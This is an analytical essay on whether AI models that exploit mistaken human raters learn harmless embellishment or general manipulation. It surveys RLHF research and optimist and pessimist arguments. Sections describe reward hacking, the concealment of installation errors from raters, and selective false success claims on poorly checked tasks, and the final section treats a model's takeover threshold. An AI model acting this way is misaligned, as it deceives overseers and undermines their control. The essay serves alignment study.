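# Whether exploiting mistaken human raters makes AI systems cosmetically or dangerously misaligned

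## How raters' mistakes become a training signal

Companies train AI models such as chatbots and coding assistants partly on people's judgments. A rater, who is paid to judge a model's outputs during training, picks whichever of two answers seems better, and training then makes answers like that one more common. Raters make mistakes, such as missing a bug, believing a citation to an article that does not exist, or preferring the answer that agrees with them. A model trained on many such judgments learns from the mistakes as well as from the correct judgments, and AI safety researchers disagree about what it learns from the mistakes.

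Some people expect models that exploit raters' mistakes to learn mostly embellishment, such as flattery, overselling and making work look more finished than it is. Others expect a model rewarded for fooling its raters to learn manipulation, and to become more dangerous as it becomes more capable. Still others think serious harm builds up gradually from work that merely scores well, without any plan to deceive. All three views start from the same mechanism, in which a rater's wrong judgment shapes a model's behaviour.

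### From comparison to behaviour

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, divides it into three stages. First, developers take a model trained to predict text and train it further on good answers written by people. Second, the model produces several answers to the same prompt, raters compare them, and developers use the comparisons to train a separate reward model, which predicts what raters would prefer. Third, the original model (called the "policy") produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

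The link between comparisons and scores is a simple formula, which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B))

R is the reward model's score, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. The policy then maximises its average score minus a penalty for drifting from the model it started as. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task as intended. The penalty strongly discourages exploits that require a large drift, but it barely discourages a slightly more confident tone, which requires little. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore seems too generous when it credits the penalty with preventing reward hacking.

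No human sees most of the answers that shape the policy in the last stage, so a rater's mistake reaches the policy through the reward model. When a rater prefers a worse answer, the reward model learns to reward whatever made that answer attractive, and the policy produces more of it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that commercial developers repeat this process with fresh comparisons and updated reward models. Later raters therefore judge a model that earlier raters' mistakes have already shaped. Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but the policy still learns from the raters' mistakes.

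### Four kinds of judge

"Fooling the judges" can mean fooling at least four different things, and evidence about one does not automatically hold for another.

Paid raters follow instructions and work under time pressure. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists ways their ratings can go wrong, including implicit biases that models amplify during training and hostile raters who deliberately poison the data.

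The reward model stands in for the rater. It learns any consistent mistake in the raters' comparisons and adds errors of its own, because it has to score answers unlike any the raters compared. A policy can exploit those added errors without fooling anyone, since the highest-scoring answer may look absurd to a human reader. Exploiting a reward model is therefore weak evidence that a policy can deceive people.

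End users also act as raters when they click to approve an answer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives ChatGPT as an example, because its users rate answers without seeing the web pages the model consulted, and OpenAI's privacy policy allows the company to train on that feedback. Users have no rating guidelines and often have a personal stake in the answer, so flattery is more likely to win approval from them than from paid raters.

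For tasks with checkable results, developers replace the reward model with an automated grader, either a program or another language model, that marks each answer right or wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of how such graders err. Programs that compare a final answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. Software tests err by accepting wrong answers. An automated attacker found a known-bad fix that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs. Language models acting as judges tend to approve too readily, and some will approve a response consisting of a single colon. Some graders also see only part of an agent's work. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026), a model is given the instruction and a screenshot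 of the final screen, and decides whether the agent completed its task.

Much of the cleanest evidence comes from automated graders, because experimenters can plant a known fault in them and compare every grade with the correct one. But Gupta and Joshi rightly note that their work mostly leaves out models of human preference. Unlike a string-matching program, human raters can grow suspicious or tired, and they can compare notes with colleagues.

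### Errors that average out and errors that stick

A rater who clicks the wrong button does little damage. Suppose raters would favour the better of two answers 80% of the time, but they misclick at random a fifth of the time. The better answer still wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of comparisons. The reward model learns a smaller gap between the answers, but it still scores the better one higher, and more data makes its estimate of the gap more precise. If raters instead consistently prefer reports stating that all tests passed, whether or not that is true, more data makes the problem worse because the reward model learns that preference more exactly.

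*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random and systematic errors precisely for automated graders. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. It is systematic if its probability also depends on the question or on other features of the answer, such as a keyword, in which case a model can learn to trigger or avoid the error. The researchers trained two small open models on long decimal sums, using deliberately faulty graders. Random errors mostly delayed learning. A grader that rejected correct answers in a common format also mostly delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid that format.

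Wrongful acceptance reduced true accuracy, but how much depended on the fault. One faulty grader passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another passed any answer containing "python". According to Gupta and Joshi's review, true accuracy stalled at 64.3% under the "Certainly" fault and fell to 0.6% under the "python" fault, compared with 85.6% under a faultless grader. The "Certainly" fault did less damage because the model added a cheerful opening and still did mostly correct arithmetic. Under the "python" fault, it wrote something resembling a program and made up a number for the program's result.

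A grader's error rate is a poor predictor of how much its errors harm training. Egashira and colleagues built a grader that rejected every answer in English. At first it failed nearly every answer, but it only slowed training, because one model switched to Chinese and the other got past the language detector with repetitive filler words. They also compared a grader that accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the correct answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided grader accepted strictly fewer wrong answers but produced worse models.

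Models don't always tolerate wrong rewards in training. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which one model scored 72% on a mathematics test after the experimenters flipped the rewards on 40% of its training questions, compared with 76% after training on clean rewards. In the same work, a different model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, suggest that some rater errors persist in trained models because training favours simple rules. If honest help is the simplest pattern that fits the feedback, a model may learn it and ignore scattered mistakes. Sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, is harder to avoid this way because "agree with the user" is also a simple rule that fits much of the feedback. This explanation fits the grader results, but their own small experiments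 test a remedy and don't demonstrate it.

Random and systematic errors are harder to tell apart in human ratings than in a decimal sum. If tired raters skim long answers, for example, their seemingly random mistakes are triggered by length, and the model can learn that trigger as it would a keyword.

### When a false claim pays

A numerical example shows how good raters have to be. A model attempts 100 tasks and solves 60. On the other 40, it can admit failure or claim success. Raters believe every true claim of success. They give 1 point for a claim of success they believe, 0.3 for an admitted failure, and 0 for a false claim they catch.

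An honest model averages (60 × 1 + 40 × 0.3) / 100 = 0.72. A model that always claims success averages 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − d), where d is the share of false claims that raters catch.

| Share of false claims caught | Always claims success | Admits failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 70% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The break-even point comes from the failed tasks alone, because both models earn the same on the 60 they solve. A false claim earns 1 − d on average and an admission earns 0.3, so the two are equal when d = 0.7. Below 70% detection, training pushes towards false claims. In general:

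break-even detection = (reward if believed − reward for admitting) / (reward if believed − reward if caught)

Developers can therefore lower the threshold without making raters better at catching lies. If a caught lie scores −1 instead of 0, the threshold falls to 0.7 / 2 = 35%. Raising the reward for an admission from 0.3 to 0.6 would instead lower it to 40%, though the model would then have less to gain from solving hard tasks.

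Training can still reward false claims when average detection is above the threshold. Suppose raters catch every false claim on 20 of the failed tasks and half of them on the other 20. Average detection is 75%, and claiming success on every task earns 0.70, less than honest reporting. But a model that reports failure on the 20 easy-to-check tasks and falsely claims success on the other 20 earns (60 + 20 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.76. Training can find this policy if some feature separates the two groups, such as the length of the log a rater would have to read.

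Averages don't fully predict what a model learns, because training can only reinforce behaviour that the model produces at least occasionally. A loophole must also earn reward reliably enough for the model to learn it. Gupta and Joshi report that when the "python" trick in Egashira and colleagues' experiments worked only half the time, the models did not exploit it.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

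The detection rate is given in the 100-task example, but Lang and colleagues derive a similar threshold from what raters can see. In their model, an AI system passes through a sequence of states, each with a true value, and the sum of these values is the return, G. The rater sees only observations, such as a log file, and forms a belief about which sequence of states produced them. The rater then prefers the log with the higher expected return under that belief. If developers apply ordinary RLHF to these preferences, as though the rater had seen everything, they recover a reward that measures how good each sequence looks, which Lang and colleagues call G_obs.

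The gap between the two can go either way. Overestimation error is the amount by which a sequence looks better than it is, and underestimation error the amount by which it looks worse. From these they define two failures, each measured against a policy that is truly optimal:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy raises the average overestimation error and looks better to the rater as a result.
- Overjustification: the policy lowers the average underestimation error, but at a cost in true value. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work happened and leaves no time to plan the next.

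Their main theorem is that a policy that looks best but is not must show at least one of the two failures, compared with a policy that is truly best but does not look it. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises apparent value and lowers true value, so apparent value minus true value increases. That difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so overestimation must have grown or underestimation must have shrunk.

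In a simple example of deceptive inflation, an assistant installs a graphics driver and then tries to install a second package, CUDA. It can run the second installation normally, in which case an error appears in the log, or add a command that discards error messages. The rater values a visible failure at −5 and a hidden one at −5 − r, where r measures how much the rater minds concealment. When the log shows nothing after the driver, the rater suspects with probability p that the assistant hid a failure, and otherwise assumes that it never tried the second installation, which is worth 0. Hiding errors therefore looks better to the rater when p(5 + r) is less than 5, or p is below 5 / (5 + r), which is the break-even formula with suspicion in place of detection. If the rater considers a hidden failure twice as bad as a visible one, r is 5 and the threshold is one half.

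Unlike detection, suspicion can also penalize honest behavior. Suppose CUDA is so unlikely to install that the assistant should stop after installing the driver. A very suspicious rater reads the short log as a cover-up, so RLHF favours visibly attempting an installation that will probably fail, which is an example of overjustification. In a companion example, the assistant can turn on lengthy logging that the rater would rather not read. If the rater trusts a quiet log too little, RLHF favours the lengthy one, but if the rater trusts it too much, RLHF favours skipping the work altogether and letting the rater assume it succeeded.

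Developers can sometimes correct for this by modelling what raters believe. In four simulated cases, a learner that knew the rater's beliefs exactly found the best policy in three where ordinary RLHF had failed, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of the three to luck. In the fourth, the feedback did not contain enough information, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, and developers cannot learn from comparisons of logs how much the rater values the difference. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the idea of treating feedback as a judgement of the behaviour that the rater believed had occurred. It mentions an early RLHF experiment in which people watching a video rewarded a robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it.

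The theorem is proved for a simplified setting in which the same state always produces the same observation, training finds the optimum, and a single rater weighs expected values consistently. Lang and colleagues concede that no human computes beliefs over whole sequences of events. They also leave out the case where the AI system tells the rater what happened, which is normal for a chatbot and probably easier to abuse. *RLHS* (2025), however, argues that the problem extends beyond hidden logs to anything the rater is seriously uncertain about, including future consequences. The theorem shows that an incentive exists, and researchers have since tested with human judges whether trained models act on it.

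### What "cosmetic or dangerous" runs together

"Deceptive inflation," as Lang and colleagues define it, doesn't require intention, though the term sounds like a judgment of the model's character. The installer that discards error messages earns the same reward whether it has a detailed picture of its rater or training has strengthened its habit of appending a particular command.

People in this debate usually distinguish cosmetic from dangerous misalignment. Cosmetic misalignment is embellished or subtly wrong output whose harm stays within the task. Dangerous misalignment is a tendency to deceive or manipulate that carries over to new settings and could do severe harm. This distinction combines three separate questions.

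The harm an output does depends largely on where it is used. A false "all tests passed" is a nuisance in a hobby project, but it could kill someone if the software runs an infusion pump, even though the model and its training may be identical.

A model trained on a rater's errors may or may not represent them as errors. Harris and colleagues use a distinction from Paul Christiano and others between a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents as true, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. They cite studies in which researchers could predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true, even when the text was misleading. Those findings bear only on whether a model represents a claim as false. To do what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls playing the training game, the model would also have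 to represent that the rater will miss the falsehood, and act on that for the sake of reward.

A model might claim unearned success only on the kind of task where raters rewarded it, or it might become more broadly disposed to mislead whoever is checking its work. The "Certainly" model picked up a verbal tic and the "python" model learned to fabricate a program's output, both in response to the same sort of fault in a grader. A score on decimal sums cannot show whether either habit would carry over to another setting.

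Any combination of answers is possible. One model may confidently give a patient the wrong dose without representing anyone's error, while another may track its rater's weakness for tidy formatting in detail and do nothing worse than add headings. In the 100-task example, either kind of model could earn an average reward of 0.80, so the developers cannot tell from the reward curve alone which kind they have trained.

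## The view that exploited raters yield mostly embellished or sloppy work

Hardly anyone defends this whole view, but several people defend part of it. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that rewarding a model does not by itself make the model want reward. Some heavy users of current models think the models' flattery and overselling are habits with no aim behind them. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argue that AI is easy to control, and they put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, according to Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, takes the danger of an AI takeover seriously but expects researchers to be able to study reward hacking well before it becomes catastrophic.

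Together, these positions suggest that a model trained on raters' mistakes will mostly learn to embellish, and that developers will have time to correct it. But they depend on different assumptions, and some are much better supported than others.

### What reinforcement strengthens

Turner's argument, which he first made in 2022, starts from what the training algorithm does. Developers usually run RLHF with policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy's internal weights after each scored answer roughly like this:

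change in weights ∝ (score − average score) × (direction that makes this answer more likely)

The score sets only the size and sign of the adjustment, and the policy need not represent the score at all. Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", strengthening whatever computation led to the rewarded action. When a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its ability to spot rubbish and its tendency to pick it up. If the robot never generated a plan to press the reward button, training cannot strengthen that plan.

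Suppose a rater believes a model's false claim that "all tests passed". The model may have written this because its reports usually end that way, because it misread the log, or because it predicted that the rater would not open the log. The rater's approval is the same in all three cases, but it strengthens manipulation only if the model was reasoning about the rater.

A common reply is that training selects for high reward and so will produce a model that seeks reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for reproductive fitness but did not produce animals that optimise for it. Selection also favours anything that reliably accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

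This answer works less well for raters' mistakes. As long as raters judge correctly, training does not separate good work from approval, because the two go together. But when raters misjudge a task, training favours what they approve of over good work. Even then, training does not distinguish a model that seeks approval from one that has merely picked up a confident tone.

Pope expects a confident tone because he thinks neural networks favour short chains of computation, and always sounding confident takes fewer steps than modelling a rater and deciding what would fool them. He thinks networks favour short chains because there are more ways to fit a short chain into a network than a long one.

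The strength of these arguments depends on what the model knows when reinforcement learning begins. Turner has withdrawn one of his original arguments, that a model could not learn to seek reward early in training because it would not yet know about reward. Language models have read about reward, raters and reward hacking before reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen any thoughts they have about them. Pope's argument has a similar weakness, because a model that already contains a good picture of human judges may need only a few extra steps to use it.

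The length of training also matters. Suppose 95% of a model's false claims of success come from habit and 5% from a deliberate judgment about what the rater will miss. Raters accept 60% of the habitual claims and 90% of the deliberate ones, because the deliberate ones avoid anything easy to check. If developers repeatedly train the model to imitate the accepted answers, the ratio of deliberate to habitual claims grows by half each round, from 1 to 19 at the start to a deliberate majority after eight rounds. If raters accepted both kinds equally often, the deliberate share would stay at 5% however long training ran.

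People also dispute which algorithms the argument covers. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, cites the pseudonymous writer gwern, who says reward is the target for many kinds of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner wrote mainly about methods that do not plan ahead with a model of their environment, which include the usual RLHF algorithms. In *Appendices without specific countermeasures*, Cotra replies to optimists in general that anyone who expects a powerful model not to play the training game is claiming to know a particular way in which training falls short.

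Turner has said publicly what result would prove his prediction wrong. Across varied tasks, a model would have to choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward more than 70% of the time. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal, for instance by deceiving whoever assigns it, and to have learned this from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward. A model's written reasoning isn't enough evidence on its own, since "higher reward" may only refer to doing well.

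This is a demanding test, and a model could regularly fool raters without meeting it. Turner agrees that models often exploit loopholes, for example by writing the expected test results straight into a program. Hiding errors can be a habit, just as sounding confident can. His argument is a good reason not to assume that trained models want reward, but it doesn't show that a model that doesn't want reward will do little harm.

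### Habits that do not adapt

Someone who flatters people to get what they want will usually stop when the flattery stops working. Researchers can test a model similarly by changing the circumstances so that a behaviour no longer serves its supposed purpose. The behaviour is a reflex if the model carries on regardless, but if the model finds another way to the same result, it is pursuing that result.

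Many everyday faults look like reflexes on this test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has verbal mannerisms that irritate many users. Some users report that the model can explain accurately why a mannerism doesn't work on them, but can hardly stop using it. A plausible guess is that a language model judge rewarded the phrasing everywhere during training, so the model never had to learn when to use it. Defenders of the reflex reading say the same about the overselling that Ryan Greenblatt describes.

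Perhaps the model is still trying to please a judge from its training rather than the user. But a model seriously trying to satisfy a judge of user satisfaction should respond to the user's complaints, because the judge would see them in the transcript.

Reflexes are less dangerous because they work only in situations that resemble training. If every training environment had the same security hole, and one command always exploited it, a model might learn to run that command at the start of each session, even on machines where it couldn't work. This would be annoying, but a model that knew only that command couldn't break into an unfamiliar system.

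Current models can do much more than embellish their work or do it sloppily. When one exploit fails, they can move on to another, which takes more than reflex. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, could not give OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a meaningful score on its tasks because the model cheated so much. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation combined several methods of attack to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

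People who favour the reflex reading accept this. They think adaptive cheating appears mainly when a task looks like a graded exercise, with a clear goal and a score at the end, and that ordinary users see mostly leftover habits. One user who gave Claude models a running score found that they fixated on raising it and ignored its purpose. The same user got much better work after removing the score and giving the models the rubric as a description of what was wanted. The comparison was informal, so it is only weak evidence.

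1a3orn (2026), in *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, has heard from many people whose models seem to lie and cheat constantly, and from many others who never see it. The difference could depend on whether the task looks graded. But people who see little cheating may also set shorter tasks and check in more often, while others leave agents alone for hours with very hard ones. Some models may cheat only after they run out of honest approaches.

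Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving models the same work and independently varying the visible score, the time without supervision and the difficulty. If cheating rose with difficulty but the score made no difference, the graded-exercise explanation would be wrong.

A model that cheats only when a task looks graded needs some situational awareness to recognise the grading, whereas a pure reflex needs none. This makes the explanation less comforting than it sounds. Comparing answers for a rater is also graded, so we should expect adaptive exploitation there.

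More varied training may also make reflexes more flexible. A habit of boasting to beginners and sounding modest to experts already requires telling the two apart, and it's hard to say when such a habit becomes a strategy. The clearest evidence against calling the behavior a reflex would be a model that responds to a user's distrust of its displays of honesty by dropping them and winning the user's trust some other way.

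### How much reward comes from honest work

If raters judge most answers correctly, most of the reward goes to good work, and the raters' mistakes should change a model's behaviour only slightly. Neural networks can tolerate a lot of error in their training data. A network can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as no single wrong label appears as often as the right one.

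In the earlier 100-task example, a model that always claims success averages 0.80 when raters catch half of its false claims. Of that, 0.60 comes from tasks it actually solved, so it would lose far more by neglecting the work than by admitting its failures.

Pope adds that developers have unusually good tools for finding and fixing marginal failures. They choose the training data, set the reward for each action and can test a model in millions of situations, while parents and schools have nothing comparable. Writing when GPT-4 was OpenAI's latest assistant, he also said that each of the company's assistants had been more robustly aligned than the one before.

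The digits result is about errors that don't all point the same way, whereas raters often make the same mistake repeatedly. Averages also hide the incentive to make false claims, since whether a false claim is rewarded depends only on the failed tasks. A model that can tell which tasks it has failed can work honestly on the rest and still lie about every failure.

Honest work also stops earning most of the reward when tasks get hard enough. The table uses the same scoring and 50% detection rate and varies only the number of tasks solved.

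| Tasks solved out of 100 | Points from solved tasks | Points from believed false claims | Share from false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 5 | 5% |
| 60 | 60 | 20 | 25% |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 82% |

1a3orn notes that developers prefer to train models on tasks at the edge of their competence, where a model will probably fail on a single attempt but succeed at least once in 64 attempts. Such tasks are much closer to the bottom row than the top one. Automated graders mark many of them and may catch more than half of the false claims, but the marginal-error argument still fits everyday chat better than hard, long-running work.

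This view also fits early training better than late training. At first, a model can raise its score a lot by becoming more competent. Once it has made most of those gains, more of any further improvement in its score has to come from the grader's mistakes.

Developers' control over the reward doesn't fully solve this either. They can decide how many points a correct answer earns, but someone still has to recognise the correct answer. A commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that AI systems smarter than people might behave well until they were given tasks that people could hardly oversee, and then defect. Testing in millions of situations would not reveal this if the model could recognise the tests. So Pope's argument holds only if the model has limited situational awareness or the tests look like real use.

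The marginal-error argument can be tested experimentally. It implies that exploitation should shrink roughly in step with raters' mistakes, and that a few mistakes should never produce a model that exploits them everywhere. Egashira and colleagues' experiments include a counterexample to the second prediction, at least for small models doing sums. Their "python" grader had only one fault, but true accuracy fell to almost nothing.

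### Studying the problem before it is dangerous

Christiano's argument doesn't depend on rater errors being harmless. In a published discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture in December 2022, he said that researchers can almost certainly study reward hacking in the laboratory in advance. He said they can also measure whether a remedy works, in a way that should carry over to the case he fears, where seizing control becomes the best way for an AI system to earn reward. He thought researchers had a better than even chance of doing the same for systems that behave well only to pursue hidden aims later, if such systems appear.

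His reason is that most proposed remedies rest on claims researchers can check in weaker models. For example, a safety method might work only if a model cannot distinguish an artificial test from real use. Researchers can measure whether today's models can tell the two apart, so they don't have to wait for a disaster to learn the method has failed.

Alfour expected remedies to fail once models were used outside the laboratory. For example, a model that keeps notes on the internet may store some of its information outside its own neural network, where tools for inspecting the network would not find it. Christiano asked why that failure should happen at about the same time as the catastrophe. If it happened earlier, researchers would have a chance to notice it and respond.

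Christiano described one way in which the warning might not come. An AI system tries to cheat, its overseers correct it, and it learns to behave. Later it becomes capable enough to disable the overseers and does so, without a series of failed attempts first. He hoped researchers could demonstrate this jump on a small scale with a weaker system. He also worried that training with human evaluators might suppress takeover attempts only up to roughly human ability. Even a convincing demonstration might not slow development for long, since in his median bad scenario concern about the risk delays it by one to two years.

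Early study works best if a laboratory model does not detect that it is in a laboratory, or behaves the same way when it does. Researchers also need to train it long enough for the relevant behaviour to appear. The strongest evidence against Christiano's view would be a remedy that passed every check on weaker models and then failed without warning on a stronger one.

He was right that researchers would get plenty of reward hacking to study, but correcting it has proved harder. By 2026 developers had known about the problem for years and frontier models were still reward hacking, which counts against the expectation that early study would quickly lead to a fix.

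### An optimist's explanation of persistent hacking

1a3orn claims to be "comparatively optimistic about AI alignment in general" and says that optimists should therefore be confused by persistent hacking. They don't think the hacking looks like scheming for power, but they count it as evidence against AI systems being easy to steer.

The standard explanation is that some training environments, the simulated tasks on which developers train agents, have exploitable graders, which careful work does not always prevent. 1a3orn cites an audit by the research organisation Epoch, which found errors in about a third of the official solutions to its own expert-reviewed mathematics problems. OpenAI audited part of SWE-bench Verified and found that 18.8% of the tasks it checked had tests for features the task description didn't mention. A model trained on such tasks would sometimes have to guess which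 answer the grader would accept. But developers know about exploitable graders and have been fixing them, so 1a3orn looks for further causes.

The essay mainly suggests that training may not teach a model to tell the user when it gets stuck, as a good assistant would. Many training environments may have no simulated user to tell, so the model is never rewarded for admitting failure, only for continuing to try. Other environments may reward a model for reporting that a file is missing, but only on short tasks. The model could then learn to report problems early on but never after hours of work.

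Environments built by different companies may also differ on when a model should ask a question, refuse, or hand back partial work. A model with no consistent rule to learn falls back on what 1a3orn calls "obscenely single-minded task persistence".

1a3orn's essay compares simulated users to human raters. Raters disagree with each other, and a model cannot learn each one's preferences, so it settles on vague answers that most of them will accept. If this is right, some sloppy work comes from disagreement between raters, even if none of them is fooled. 1a3orn admits having no direct evidence that simulated users are inconsistent. Developers could test the idea by training two otherwise similar models, one with consistent simulated users and one with inconsistent ones, then giving both a long task that cannot be done.

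The second explanation involves a pattern of internal activity resembling desperation. Anthropic researchers found that this pattern appears when a model keeps failing a task and is linked to cheating. Models trained at the edge of their competence fail often, and 1a3orn suggests that even when a model finally succeeds honestly, the reward also strengthens the desperate state that came before the success.

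An experiment described in the essay makes this more plausible. Researchers gave a model Python problems and told it that it could write special cases to get past incorrect tests. They threw out every solution that did so, checked many of the remaining solutions by hand, and trained a model on what was left, with the permission removed. The trained model still wrote special cases far more often than it had before training. The researchers did not measure desperation, so the result supports only the general idea that a tendency can survive in the reasoning behind honest answers.

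This partly supports the view that the damage stays cosmetic, because it explains persistent cheating without assuming that the model wants reward or plans to deceive anyone. But it also means that a rater who never accepted a bad answer could still train a model that cheats, so removing raters' mistakes might not remove the behaviour.

1a3orn has a less developed idea that suggests wider harm. A model that learns to write "rubric-targeted slop" may be able to detect that its answers are worse than they look, and may come to act like a system that writes slop everywhere.

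The essay ends with a bet that the misbehaviour is largely a data problem. 1a3orn thinks four to ten people could probably explain it in a month or two by reading the reward code and the model's written reasoning, if they had an unbiased sample of 10% or 20% of the environments used to train the model. If they found well-built graders and consistent simulated users, and the model trained on them still cheated, 1a3orn's main explanation would be seriously weakened.

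## The view that rewarding undetected deception teaches manipulation

1a3orn traces persistent cheating mainly to badly built training environments, which developers could fix. Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), describes a danger that would remain in well-built environments. A model that understands its raters can find the cases they misjudge, and training rewards it for exploiting those mistakes. Cotra expects such a model to learn a general strategy of looking good to whoever controls its reward. She thinks that strategy would probably end in an attempted takeover once people can no longer follow what the model is doing.

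### Three assumptions

Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains one model, Alex, to do everything a scientist can do at a computer. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people using computers. Magma then trains it by reinforcement learning on many kinds of task. People supply much of the reward, and automated measures such as game scores supply the rest. Cotra claims that a takeover by misaligned AI is more likely than not if three assumptions hold:

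- Racing forward: AI companies train the most powerful models they can, and do not pause before a model could defeat all of humanity.
- Human feedback scales far: this kind of training, with larger models and harder tasks, eventually produces models that can advance science on their own.
- Naive safety effort: companies work hard to make models behave well in everyday use, but take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover.

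Cotra finds it plausible that human feedback scales far. She adopts the other two assumptions to work out what would happen without special precautions, and does not claim they are true. She also expects real development to be slower and messier than in the story, with more specialised models and no clear line between training and use, though she doubts this would change the conclusion. Her "more likely than not" is therefore conditional on those assumptions and not directly comparable to the 1% risk of extinction that Pope and Belrose give.

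### Knowing how the rater judges

The argument depends on situational awareness, meaning that a model knows it is a model, how it is trained and who judges it. Cotra treats this awareness as a matter of degree. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could say that OpenAI had trained it but could not reliably predict text describing its own design. A dog has some awareness of its situation, since it can learn that it is less likely to get into trouble if nobody sees it steal food. A university student has more, and may know how a professor's politics affect marks.

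Cotra expects Alex to understand its position better than the student does. Every rating carries some information about what raters notice, believe and like. A model that can do AI research must also understand how people train models. Magma could try to hide these facts, but a model that didn't know them would be far less useful.

A model with this knowledge can play the training game, which means making its behaviour look as good as possible to the people who control its reward, even when it knows this goes against their intentions. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have received more reward for hiding what it knew about the solar system than for reporting it. A model running a supply chain could improve the daily efficiency that managers see by making the chain more vulnerable to rare shortages, which they tend to overlook.

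Cotra concedes that this would not necessarily be an existential threat. If Alex only told raters white lies, tailored its answers to their politics and put extra effort into whatever they could easily measure, it would do some harm, but so do students, employees and advertisers who behave the same way. Evidence that models flatter people and oversell their work doesn't settle her dispute with those who expect cosmetic misalignment, because both sides could agree on which lies a model told in training and still disagree about why it told them.

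Her claim is about the strategy behind the lies. She argues that training on fallible ratings does not push a model towards plain honesty and obedience, because some other strategy gets higher ratings. That strategy may look like honesty nearly all the time while people are watching closely, and the danger is how it carries over to settings where they are not.

### When it pays to model the rater

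In the 100-task example, training might favour lying only about poorly checked failures, because this could earn more than honesty. That could happen if raters caught 80% of false claims on 30 of the 40 failures and 50% on the other 10, with the same scoring of 1 point for a believed claim of success and 0.3 for an admitted failure.

A model that lies about every failure earns 0.71, less than the 0.72 it would earn by being honest. But if it lies only about the 10 poorly checked failures, it earns (60 + 30 × 0.3 + 10 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.74.

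A model can gain reward by lying even if it knows little about its raters. Compared with admitting failure, lying about a poorly checked task gains 0.2 on average, and lying about a well-checked task loses 0.1. Lying therefore increases the model's average reward when more than a third of its lies are about poorly checked tasks. If it chose at random which failures to lie about, a quarter of its lies would be about such tasks, so even a weak clue about what raters overlook can raise the share above a third.

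But the clue doesn't have to be about raters. If the 10 poorly checked failures all have long logs, the rule "claim success when the log is long" also earns 0.74. This rule and an understanding of raters lead to different results only when the raters change. Suppose new raters read long logs carefully but cannot follow statistics, so a different 10 failures are poorly checked.

| What the model does | Original raters | New raters |
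|---|---|---|
| Admits every failure | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Always claims success | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Lies when the log is long | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Lies where it expects the rater to miss it | 0.74 | 0.74 |

A model that understands its raters keeps its advantage, while a model that follows a fixed rule does worse than an honest one. Cotra makes a similar point about varied training in Cold Takes' *Appendices* to her essay, arguing that a model that keeps meeting unfamiliar tasks does better by working out how to earn the most reward on each one than by relying on habits. Varied tasks and raters should disrupt crude habits such as lying about long logs, but they also increase the reward for figuring out who is judging.

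However, further training could teach the rule-following model a new rule. A model that understands the rater keeps its advantage only if raters' blind spots change faster than the rule-following model can learn new rules. Cotra doesn't estimate how often that happens.

### When people lose track of the work

In Cotra's story, Alex passes Magma's safety tests, and the company deploys hundreds of thousands or millions of copies. The copies research computer chips, software and AI itself, which leads to more copies and more capable ones. Cotra compares Magma's researchers to someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. The researchers still send rewards, but they can judge only crude signs, such as whether profits are rising and people seem better off.

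In the laboratory, the best way for a model to earn reward was mostly to do what people wanted and occasionally manipulate them. When people can no longer follow a model's work, it may earn more reward by seizing control of whatever determines the reward. People cannot always give the maximum reward, because they make mistakes and because training works only if better results earn more than worse ones. A model that controlled its own reward could set it to the maximum and keep it there.

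Suppose that cooperation earns 74% of the maximum reward indefinitely, a successful takeover earns all of it, and a failed attempt earns nothing. A model that cares only about future reward would attempt a takeover once its chance of success exceeded 74%. If cooperation earned 99%, it would wait until its chance exceeded 99%. Higher rewards for cooperation would delay the attempt, but a model that kept growing more capable relative to people could still reach the threshold.

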